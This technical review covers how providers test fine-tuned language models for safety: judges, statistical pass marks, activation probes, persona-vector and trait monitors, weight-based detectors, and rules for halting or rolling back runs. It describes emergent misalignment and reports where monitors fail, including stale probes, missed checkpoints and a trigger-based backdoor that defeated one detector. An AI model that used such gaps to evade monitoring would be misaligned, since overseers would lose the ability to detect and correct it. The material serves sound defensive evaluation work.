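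The two judges also disagreed about models tuned on Alpaca, which write full sentences, so incoherence was not the only source of conflicting results. Compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates, which suggests that the models often gave safe answers without refusing. For the smallest Llama model, the harm rate fell between the first and last epochs while the compliance rate rose overall, so whether further training seemed to help depended on the judge.

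The choice of questions also affected the results. After tuning on GSM8K, Llama 8B had a harm rate well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on 500 BeaverTails questions that the researchers had selected for clearly harmful intent. A provider using only one of these sets could report that tuning had made the model safer or less safe, depending on which set it used.

The study covered only English questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may better retain their ability to write full answers. Its results are still a good reason to use more than one test suite and to read some of the answers.

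### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. A trace can contain harmful instructions even when the final answer is a polite refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore judged the two parts separately and counted a response as unsafe if either part was:

$$h_{\text{any}} = \max(h_{\text{trace}},\ h_{\text{answer}})$$

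Each *h* is 1 if the judge finds harmful help and 0 if not.

One study tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest increase could have been due to chance. The increase was between 5.2 and 13.4 points when unsafe reasoning traces were counted as well, so judging only the final answers would have missed part of the problem.

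A judge that sees the whole response at once can also miss unsafe content. In 41 of 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, the judge labelled the final answer unsafe when it saw the answer alone, then labelled the complete response safe. The researchers' software showed the judge only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of long texts, so it could miss harmful material in the middle.

Responses that end before the final answer need to be counted separately, because counting them as safe can make a model look safer than it is. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe answers in 18.3% of the cases where it finished. Counting its unfinished responses as safe would lower that rate to 11.7%.

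Some services hide the trace from users, so harmful text in it may never reach them. The provider can still read the trace, and should report the rate of harmful text in traces separately from the rate in final answers. A trace without harmful text proves little by itself, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Four answers labelled

Suppose a café owner asks a tuned model to write a customer review of a visit that never happened. The table labels four invented answers to this request, and its refusal measure uses SORRY-Bench's definition.

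| Type | Answer | Refusal measure | Harm measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't write a review of a visit that didn't happen." | Refusal | Safe |
| Deflection | "Real reviews work better. Try leaving a card on each table asking for one." | Refusal, because it gives no help with the fake review | Safe |
| Incoherence | "C" | Refusal, though it is better to record it separately | Safe, but a judge may label it unsafe |
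| Compliance | "Best flat white in town, and they remembered my name!" | Compliance | Harmful if the policy covers deception, otherwise safe |

The compliance rate is one in four, or 25%. The harm rate is also 25% if the provider's policy prohibits fake reviews, but 0% if it covers only violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. A simple search for refusal phrases would count only the first answer as a refusal, giving a compliance rate of 75%.

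A faulty harm judge could flag the "C" as harmful and miss the fake review, which looks innocent to a judge that doesn't see the request. Because the two mistakes cancel out, the reported rate would still be 25%, and the provider would notice them only by reading the answers.

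## Setting a pass mark that chance does not decide

Once a judge has labelled the answers, the provider must decide whether the harmful compliance rate is low enough. Different prompts, or new answers to the same prompts, would have produced a slightly different rate. If the pass mark leaves no margin for this variation, chance decides whether models close to the mark pass. The provider also has to set the mark before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose one that lets the model pass.

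### A fixed limit or a limit on the rise

A provider can cap the tuned model's rate of compliance with harmful requests, or cap Δ*h*, the rise in that rate over the original model. The choice matters because original models differ widely. Cao and colleagues put 288 harmful requests to eight chat models before tuning them, and compliance ranged from 0.7% to 24.3%. Ministral-8B had the highest rate, and three versions tuned on school mathematics problems had rates between 21.9% and 25.0%. A fixed limit of 20% would block all three, although tuning had barely changed their rates. Qwen3-32B started at 2.1%, and nine versions tuned on general or coding instructions had rates between 13.2% and 21.9%. The same limit would release seven of the nine, although all seven complied at least six times as often as the original.

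A fixed limit has the advantage of covering all the harm users will meet, whatever its cause. A limit on the rise in harm isolates the effect of tuning and depends less on how strict the judge is, but small rises can add up. If a customer tunes a model five times in a row and each round adds 3 points, the total rise is 15 points. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) warn about this in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* and suggest, as one remedy, comparing every version with the same fixed reference model.

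The two limits work well together. A provider might require a rate below 5% and a rise of less than 3 percentage points over the original model. If the original model already exceeds the fixed limit, blocking customers' versions won't solve the provider's problem.

### What a clean score proves

A model that refuses every test prompt may still comply with some others. If its true harmful compliance rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

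$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Prompts, all refused | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (one SORRY-Bench category) | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 30 (one HEx-PHI category) | 9.5% |
| 330 (all of HEx-PHI) | 0.9% |

A clean score is therefore fairly strong evidence across the whole suite but weak evidence within a single category. The bound also holds only for prompts like those tested. A model that refuses 330 direct requests in English could still often comply with requests in another language or with prompts containing a rare trigger.

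When the model fails some prompts, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which for a failure rate *h* is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

The true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured rate in 95% of cases. Qi and colleagues' Alpaca-tuned Llama-2 had a rate of 16.1% on 330 answers, which gives an interval from about 12% to 20%, so it is hard to distinguish from a model with a rate of 20%. This method is unreliable for small samples and for rates near zero, where a Wilson interval works better. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives the example of a 50% refusal rate measured on ten prompts, which has a Wilson interval from 24% to 76%.

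Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. SORRY-Bench's reworded prompts are not, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse several others. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors that allow for such groups and found that on one reading test they were three times as large as the simple ones. A provider would get an error that large from a ninth as many independent prompts. To account for the grouping, a provider can estimate the error by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

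### Telling a 2% rate from a 5% rate

A limit on the rise requires a comparison of two measured rates, and each has its own error. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. If the original model fails 2% of prompts and the tuned model 5%, the number of prompts each model needs for 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.02(0.98)+0.05(0.95)]}{(0.05-0.02)^2} \approx 585$$

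This is more prompts than HEx-PHI or the basic version of SORRY-Bench contains. Single categories are far too small, since with 30 prompts a provider could reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the rate reached around 25%.

The calculation assumes that each model answers its own independent sample of prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, the provider can ignore those on which they agree and look only at those on which they differ. Let *b* be the share of prompts on which only the tuned model fails, and *c* the share on which only the original fails. The number of prompts becomes

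$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,b+c-(b-c)^2\,]}{(b-c)^2}$$

In the best case, the tuned model fails on every prompt the original failed on, plus another 3% of prompts. Then *b* is 0.03, *c* is zero, and about 250 prompts are enough. If the tuned model also refuses 1% of prompts that the original answered, *b* is 0.04 and the number needed rises to about 430. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number, and it is 585 again.

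McNemar's test, which *Safety Game* (2025) applies to a safety benchmark, uses the same idea. If tuning has made no difference, new failures and new refusals should be about equally common. Suppose the original model fails 7 of 330 prompts and the tuned model fails 16, with ten new failures and one new refusal. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 1.2% of the time. Comparing the two overall rates without pairing the prompts gives about 5.5%, which many analysts would dismiss as noise.

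Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated answers can't make up for a narrow choice of questions, however. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

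### Where the burden of proof lies

A provider could release a model unless the test shows that it is too harmful, or release it only if the test shows that it is safe enough. These rules sound alike, but they treat uncertainty in opposite ways. With measured rise Δ*h*, standard error *SE* and permitted rise *m*, they are

$$\text{release unless harm is shown:}\quad \Delta h - 1.645\,SE \le m$$

$$\text{release only if safety is shown:}\quad \Delta h + 1.645\,SE \le m$$

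A small, noisy test has a large standard error, which makes it easier for an update to pass when the tester has to prove harm and harder when the evidence has to show safety. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which an update lowers a score by 20 points, the permitted fall is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The update passes about 56% of the time under the first rule, but less than 0.1% of the time under the second. A provider that blocks updates only when harm is proven therefore has an incentive to test less.

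Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, also start from the assumption that the model is unsafe, and they add a correction for the judge's mistakes. If the judge catches a share *d* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, a true limit *L* corresponds to a measured limit of

$$L' = f + (d-f)\,L$$

If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, a judge that catches 85% of harmful answers (*d*) and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones (*f*) would flag 7.1% of all answers. The provider can't use 7.1% as its pass mark, because it has only estimated *d* and *f* from a sample of human-labelled answers. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, 50 of them for harmful answers, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the mark to about 4.5%. Most of that reduction comes from uncertainty about *f*, so labelling more harmless answers would help more than judging more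 prompts. Even if a model gave no harmful answers, this judge would flag about 3% of them, which is not far below the pass mark.

### Many categories

Thresholds for separate categories give a model more chances to fail by accident. If a gate has 13 independent tests and each wrongly fails a safe model 1% of the time, the share of safe models it blocks is

$$1 - 0.99^{13} \approx 12\%$$

The real figure is probably lower, since a model that does well in one category tends to do well in others. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The software library *evalci* (2026), for example, offers Holm's procedure, which adjusts all comparisons together.

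That remedy protects safe models, but it can be dangerous in a gate that blocks only proven harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that was slightly worse than permitted in one category and fine in all the others, with 512 examples per category. When corrected for the number of tests, this kind of gate released the update in 92.7% of trials with one category and 99.7% with 32. A gate that required evidence of safety in every category released it in 2.6% of trials with 32 categories. The violation was tiny, so these releases would have done little damage.

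When a model must be shown to be safe in every category, the pass marks don't need to be corrected for the number of categories. A model that is unsafe in fraud, for example, would still have to pass the fraud test, and its chance of doing so is at most 5% however many other tests there are. But adding tests makes a safe model more likely to fail at least one. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests has only a 51% chance of passing them all.

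Small categories make this much worse. Zhang and colleagues also tried their gate on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a permitted fall of 3 points. The gate rejected every update, including those from a second experiment in which further training improved average accuracy. A provider with 25 prompts per category would have the same problem, because even with no failures the upper bound on the failure rate is 11%. The provider could write more prompts, accept looser limits for single categories, or apply the strict limit only to the overall rate and use category results to decide where to test further.

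### How much the same recipe varies

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important has changed. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, and also tuned the Llama model on its own answers. They ran each recipe with five random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They tested the resulting 150 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench's 440 basic requests.

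They also tested some models five times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores of a single tuned model generally varied more than those of the original, sometimes enough to change a researcher's conclusion. The widest gap between seeds was for the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests between models that a customer would regard as identical.

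These were small models, and scores of 0.73 and 0.82 would both fail any sensible limit. The researchers also tuned GPT-4o-mini five times on Alpaca through OpenAI's service. Its scores varied widely too, although the tuned models were on average safer than the original, perhaps because of protections that OpenAI had added.

Cao and colleagues ran a larger check, tuning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with three seeds for each of 40 pairings of model and dataset. Compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Qwen3-14B tuned on coding instructions complied with 13.2%, 35.8% or 10.1% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. In four of the 40 pairings, tuning raised compliance by at least 10 points with some seeds but not with others, so whether the model passed a 10-point limit on the rise would have depended on the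 seed.

Other recent studies mostly found less variation. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was only 0.5 to 2.5 points. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for Qwen3-8B and found gaps of up to 2.3 points in harmful answers, but up to 8 points in refusals of XSTest's harmless questions. The variation depends on the model and the data, so a provider can't rely on a margin from another study.

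Cao and colleagues tested at a temperature of zero, so the differences they found between seeds were differences in how the models behaved, not measurement error in the usual sense. A provider that tests the exact weights it will serve therefore doesn't need to average over seeds. But a pass for one training run does not carry over to another run on the same data, so every retrained model needs its own test.

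### Repeated submissions

A customer whose model fails can train another and try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

The customer need not be trying to cheat. The customer whose dataset passed OpenAI's checks and then failed with the same settings may have seen this kind of variation, though a change to the checks could also explain it. Sometimes the new model really is safer, as one of the three Qwen3-14B models was. The danger is that a harmful model passes by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly worse than permitted and each with at most a 5% chance of passing the test. At least one candidate passed in 97.5% of trials.

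Dividing the permitted error among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. A provider can do the same over time, with an error budget for each customer. To keep the total risk below 5%, it could allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that. Checkpoints also count as attempts if the customer can use any that pass. But an honest customer who tunes often will soon face a very strict test, so the provider may prefer to apply the budget only to jobs with similar data.

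Each attempt also needs fresh prompts. Once a customer has changed the training data in response to a failure, the old prompts are no longer an independent test, because the new model may have improved on those prompts and very little else.

### A rule with a zone for retesting

With a single pass mark, the provider has to pass or fail a model even when the evidence is unclear. The provider can instead set two marks, decide the clear cases at once, and collect more data on models that score between them.

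Assume that the provider wants a true harmful compliance rate below 5% and has 500 independent prompts, with another 500 in reserve. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that the judge makes no mistakes. The provider is willing to release a model at the limit no more than 5% of the time, and allots half of this risk to each round. The exact binomial probabilities then give these marks:

| Failures in the first 500 prompts | Decision |
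|---|---|
| 15 or fewer (up to 3.0%) | Release |
| 16 to 35 | Test again with the 500 reserve prompts |
| 36 or more (7.2% and above) | Withhold |

In the second round, the provider counts only the new answers and releases the model if it fails 15 or fewer. Otherwise the model stays blocked and the customer can keep using the original. There is no third round, because each extra round would increase the risk. The following table gives the chance of release for models with different true rates.

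| True rate | Released in the first round | Released in either round |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 57% | 81% |
| 4% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 2% | 4% |

This rule blocks most models at 4%, even though they are within the limit. The provider can block fewer of them by using more prompts. Raising the release mark to 5% is not an acceptable alternative, because it would let through about half of the models exactly at the limit.

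Testers can check the limit on the rise with the same prompts. Suppose the original model fails 6 of the 500 and the tuned model fails 12, with eight new failures and two prompts that only the original failed. The rise is 1.2 points, with a paired standard error of about 0.6 points, so the upper bound on the rise is roughly 2.4 points. This model meets both a 5% limit on the rate and a 3-point limit on the rise.

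Before relying on such a rule, a provider can compare two separate sets of answers from the original model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. Any rise between the two sets must be noise. If the original model's results often fall in the retest zone, the provider needs more prompts or a better judge.

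## Testing during the training run, and stopping or rolling it back

A release test happens after the provider has paid for all the training. If the model fails, the customer can only go back to the original model. A provider that also tests checkpoints during training can stop a run that is going badly, or return to an earlier checkpoint that has learned most of the task and still refuses harmful requests.

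Running the full test at every checkpoint would be slow. With 20 checkpoints and 500 prompts, the model would have to write 10,000 answers and a judge would have to label them all. It is faster to take a quick reading at each checkpoint and run the full test only when the readings look bad.

### A probe for weakening refusals

The quick reading can come from an activation probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal states to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful. Cao and colleagues tested whether a probe fitted to the original model could show how fine-tuning had affected the model's refusals.

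Their 138 tuned models came from eight chat models and five harmless datasets. They used LoRA for 120 and trained all the weights for the other 18. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nearly all the damage came from tuning on collections of general or coding instructions. Tuning on school mathematics or medical exam questions barely changed refusals, except that the mathematics raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

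Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, whose last few tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's answer begins. Cao and colleagues read the model's internal states at the last token of the request, when the model has processed the whole request, and at the last token of the template, when it is about to produce the first word of its answer.

For each of these positions, they fitted probes on the original model using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to every tuned model with 576 other requests, half of them harmful. If *z* is the probe's score for a request and *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, the separation *d′* and its retention *R* after tuning are

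$$d' = \frac{\bar z_{\text{harmful}} - \bar z_{\text{harmless}}}{s}, \qquad R = \frac{d'_{\text{tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

A retention of 1 means that the old probe separates harmful from harmless requests as well as it did in the original model.

At the end of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the rest. For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After tuning on mathematics, it still refused, and its score at the end of the template hardly changed. After tuning on Alpaca, it began planning the robbery, and the score fell about halfway to the average for harmless requests.

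Across all the tuned models, retention at the end of the template fell as harmful compliance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87. A provider that wants to know whether refusals are weakening should therefore measure retention there. Each measurement takes one pass through the model per request, and the provider doesn't need to generate an answer or use a judge.

Retention levels are not comparable between models, however. Retention was between 0.57 and 0.76 in the nine versions of Qwen3-32B whose refusals had weakened. It was lower, between 0.42 and 0.50, in five versions of Gemma-3-12B, although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points. An alarm set at 0.55 would miss all nine Qwen versions and flag all five Gemma ones. The provider therefore has to set a separate threshold for each original model, using earlier jobs whose results it knows.

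The gap also depends on the choice of requests. It was much smaller on XSTest's closely matched questions, with median retention of 0.80 where refusals had weakened and 0.96 where they had not. The researchers do not claim that the change at the end of the template causes the weaker refusals. Some change there is normal, because any fine-tuning affects the state from which the model starts its answers. Even a probe for request length lost separation at that point.

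### How early the warning comes

Cao and colleagues also followed 40 of the LoRA runs, one for each pairing of model and dataset, through their 200 steps. By the end, refusals had weakened in 22 of them. The table gives medians for each group.

| Step | Retention, refusals weakened | Retention, refusals kept | Rise in compliance, refusals weakened | Rise in compliance, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
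| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 9 points | 0 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 18 points | 0 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 20 points | 0 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 22 points | 0 |

After 25 steps, or 200 training examples, retention had already fallen by half in the runs that ended with weakened refusals, while compliance had risen only 9 of an eventual 22 points. In seven of the eight models, every one of these runs had lower retention at that point than any of the other runs.

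This gives little warning, since a provider that took readings every 50 steps would see both changes at once. The 9-point rise at step 25 is already well over the 3-point limit used as an example earlier, and a full test with a few hundred prompts would detect it. The probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute, so the provider can take readings often. These results suggest taking readings close together at the start, perhaps after 100, 200 and 400 examples, and further apart later. In a job with only ten examples there is little to monitor, so the provider has to rely on the final test.

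Finding a pattern in finished runs is also easier than predicting how a live one will end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that most evidence for early-warning signals is retrospective, because researchers study the finished model and then look back over its saved checkpoints. Cao and colleagues' comparison is also retrospective, since they grouped the runs by how they ended. A provider could take readings on live jobs for some time, without acting on them, to learn how well they predict the final result.

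### Signs of broader misalignment

A test of refusals may miss emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on secure code. The model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of harmful requests in one test suite, compared with 99.0% for the model trained on secure code. But it scored only 26.9% on a test of deception, compared with 50.0% for the other model.

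A provider can watch for this kind of change with persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic published in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal states that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method can find this direction automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. Projecting the internal states onto the vector measures how strongly the trait is present, and a provider can record this measurement at each checkpoint. A similar calculation can flag training examples that are likely to shift the model's character, including some that content filters miss.

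Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait *t*, they compared the original model's internal states under system prompts that expressed the trait with its states under prompts that contradicted it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gave a direction **d***<sub>t</sub>*. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged its internal states. If **h***<sub>k</sub>* is the average at checkpoint *k* and **h**<sub>0</sub> the average for the original model, the drift along trait *t* is

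$$\Delta s_t = (\mathbf{h}_k - \mathbf{h}_0)\cdot \mathbf{d}_t$$

A statistical model used the seven drifts to predict the share of misaligned answers that a behavioural test would find, and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. The researchers fitted the statistical model on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test covered 468 checkpoints, 217 of which were dangerous, meaning their measured rate of misaligned answers was above 6%.

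| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss, which providers already record for every job, is a poor guide to misalignment. A persona vector could be good enough to trigger full tests, since a false alarm leads to only one extra test, but a provider that relied on it alone to decide when to halt training would stop too many sound runs.

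Even the seven-trait monitor rarely gave advance warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before misalignment crossed the 6% threshold. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in the other four. The monitor's five false alarms all came in runs that later became dangerous, so none would have interrupted a safe run.

Harmless training can also cause a lot of drift. The researchers trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers moved Llama's internal states 72% as far as the dangerous ones did. But the pattern across the seven traits differed, and the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints in that experiment. An alarm based on total drift would have been much less reliable.

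### When a probe goes stale

These monitors rely on the model's internal states keeping roughly the same meaning after training changes the weights. To test how often this holds, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two small models, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of the models. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

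After LoRA tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 13.75% it ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision, a common way to cut the cost of running a model, caused a fall of at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Across all the updates, their AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmfulness and 8% for a probe that separated unsafe requests from harmless look-alikes.

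Stale probes were easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, then fitted a map from the new internal states to the old ones. With this map, the old probe worked again in all 111 cases that needed repair.

This repair suits a probe that has to recognise harmful requests in live traffic. It could defeat the purpose of a probe that reads the end of the template, because there the loss of separation is the warning. When Cao and colleagues refitted the probe on each tuned model, median retention in the models with weakened refusals rose from 0.38 to 0.67, which hid part of the change. A provider should therefore keep the end-of-template probe frozen and check its alarms against the model's answers.

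Nghiem and colleagues found that their monitor often needed recalibrating. On jobs that trained all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had not been fitted to, it missed every one, and refitting it on data from that model cut the misses to 16.4%. If the model was already misaligned when training began, recalibration did not restore reliable results. This is a problem for customers who tune the same model several times, because later jobs start from a model that earlier ones have changed.

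### Looking at the weights

A provider can also skip the prompts and examine how the weights have changed. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reference versions of a model on three kinds of data: compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of such requests, and ordinary useful tasks. Averaging the weight changes gave a harmful reference *μ<sub>C</sub>*, from the compliant answers, and a non-harmful reference *μ<sub>N</sub>*, from the other two. For a new checkpoint with weight change Δ*W*, they found the non-negative amounts *γ<sub>C</sub>* and *γ<sub>N</sub>* that gave the best fit, and used them to calculate a score:

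$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

In four models, the score rose with the share of harmful examples in the training data, with rank correlations of at least 0.986. It separated harmful jobs from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.995 even when only 5% of the examples were harmful. When the researchers kept the harmful requests but changed the answers to refusals, the scores stayed low, so the score did not depend only on the topic. Four to eight reference runs of each kind were enough. Across 300 checkpoints from five stages of training, models with higher scores also tended to be easier to attack, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.93.

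The method is probably less useful for detecting accidental damage. Its non-harmful reference includes ordinary useful data, so a model whose refusals have weakened after harmless training may well get a low score. The method also failed when toxic answers depended on a trigger, with an AUC of 0.23, which is worse than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.72 only after Bao and colleagues added references trained with the same kind of trigger.

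Without known references, changes in the weights are harder to interpret. Earlier research had linked the onset of emergent misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn while training a Qwen model in alternating stages on risky and safe financial advice. They found it around step 200 of the first stage but not in later stages, and concluded that such signals do not consistently track misalignment. The misalignment rate also fluctuated between checkpoints, so a decision to stop training based on one checkpoint would have depended partly on luck.

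### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If a run goes wrong late, an earlier checkpoint may still be good enough for the customer. Schreiber and Goldstein examined this in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds for nearly all models. Training took about 40 steps, with a checkpoint roughly every five. At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 neutral sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

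By the end of training, this had happened in seven of 23 pairings of model and seed. For each of the seven, they worked backwards to the latest checkpoint with no significant difference.

| Model and seed | Share of the task learned | Latest safe step, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | 24 |
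| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | 36 |

In five of the seven cases, stopping at that checkpoint avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. But the latest safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it was twice as late with one seed as with the other. A provider therefore can't choose a single stopping point in advance and use it for every job.

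The models in this experiment were trained to write insecure code, and even a "safe" checkpoint had learned to do so. Early stopping only kept the harm from spreading to other subjects. For Qwen3-235B, even that benefit mostly disappeared under adversarial prompts, where the early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained one.

The test for a safe checkpoint is also hard to use in practice. It compares the model with a twin trained on a harmless version of the same data, which a provider won't normally have. A checkpoint also passes unless the harm is statistically significant, so models with almost the same gap can get different results. With seed 100, the insecure version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points below its twin at the end of training (*p* = 0.051) and counted as not misaligned, while Qwen3-30B-Base with seed 200 scored 1.00 point below its twin (*p* < 0.001) and counted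 as misaligned.

Results were worse when the training data were closer to the harm the test measured. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 38.6% of the task. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task performance. Some models trained on code also became less truthful very early. In one Llama-3.1-70B run, the model had learned none of the task at the last checkpoint where it was still as truthful as its twin.

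Slower training may be an alternative. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on another narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

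### Damage that fades

A model that tests badly early in a training run can still be safe at the end. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers, harm rates generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started, and Qwen 4B finished safer. Only the smallest Llama model was more harmful on average. Part of the fluctuation came from a judge that mislabelled incoherent answers, so the models' behaviour changed less than the harm rates suggest.

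Cao and colleagues saw no such recovery, and compliance was still rising when their runs ended. But those runs used only 1,600 examples, probably less than one pass through most of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' datasets. Both results could be right if refusals weaken early and sometimes recover in longer runs.

This is a strong reason not to halt training at the first bad reading. Accuracy on the customer's task was usually highest after the final epoch, so an unnecessary halt can leave the customer with a worse model. The only downside of waiting is the extra computing time, as long as the customer can't use any checkpoint that has not passed the release gate.

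### Rules for halting and rolling back

*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes an automatic halting rule for ordinary training, intended to catch failed runs rather than unsafe models. A separate program compares the model's loss on held-out text with that of a reference run at the same step. If the loss is more than 5% above the reference at three evaluations in a row, the program stops the run. It also leaves a halt marker on disk to keep another program, which restarts crashed runs, from restarting the stopped one. If the reference values are estimates rather than measurements, the program can raise an alert but cannot stop the run.

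A safety monitor can require several failures in a row before it stops or rolls back a run. If a signal gives a false alarm at 2% of safe checkpoints, a run with 20 safe checkpoints has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. The chance of three in a row is below 0.02%. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real chance of three in a row will be higher, but requiring repeated failures still considerably reduces the risk of stopping a safe run.

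A provider could combine cheap readings and full tests as follows:

1. Take a probe reading at every saved checkpoint.
2. After two low readings in a row, run the full test, including open-ended questions that can reveal emergent misalignment.
3. If the checkpoint fails, block it but continue training, and fully test each later checkpoint until one passes.
4. After three failed tests in a row, halt the run and return to the latest checkpoint that passed.

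The following readings are invented. The job is due to run for 1,200 steps. Earlier jobs on the same original model suggest a retention threshold of 0.70. The full test has 500 harmful requests, and a checkpoint fails if it complies with more than 5% of them. The table leaves out the open-ended questions to save space.

| Step | Retention | Harmful compliance | Task accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
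| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0% | 60% | Start training |
| 100 | 0.85 | Not tested | 71% | Continue |
| 200 | 0.64 | Not tested | 77% | Continue after one low reading |
| 300 | 0.61 | 7.4% | 80% | Block this checkpoint and continue |
| 400 | 0.74 | 2.6% | 83% | Keep as a possible return point and continue |
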